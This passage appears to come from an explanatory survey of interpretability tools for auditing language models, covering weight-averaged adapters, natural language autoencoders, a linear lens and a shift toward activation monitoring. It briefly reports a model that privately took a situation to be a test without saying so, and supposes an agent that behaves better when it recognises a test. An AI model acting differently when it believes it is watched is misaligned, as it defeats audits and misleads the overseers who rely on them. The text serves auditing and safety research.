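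Adapters can also memorise the models they learn from and then do worse on models fine-tuned differently. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, address this by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models, which gives the adapter more examples with little extra computation. The method raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench models by 4.7 percentage points. They envisage training an adapter once for each base model, so that many model owners could simply attach it and ask questions.

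Natural language autoencoders translate single activations instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild it from that description. If the second model succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the activation's information. On one automated auditing test, investigators using this tool outperformed the baselines even without access to the audited model's training data.

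The tool could also help to interpret a null result, because a shopping agent that recognises a test might give better advice than usual. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. But its training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods. They have released trained versions for popular open models.

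The J++ lens is simpler. It uses one linear map per layer to list words for the concepts a model is representing, and anyone can try it in an online demonstration. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe it in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary work.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work and now mainly pursues research that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly.

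For an auditor who can't design patching experiments, the main benefit of these tools is a list of things to suspect. A description of the agent's activations still needs a comparison, because both versions of the vendor prompt mention Norvale and the description could mention it in either case without indicating bias. If an adapter or autoencoder suggests that the agent favours Norvale, the agent's owner can, without any patching, swap the parent companies and compare the two recommendations and their logit differences.
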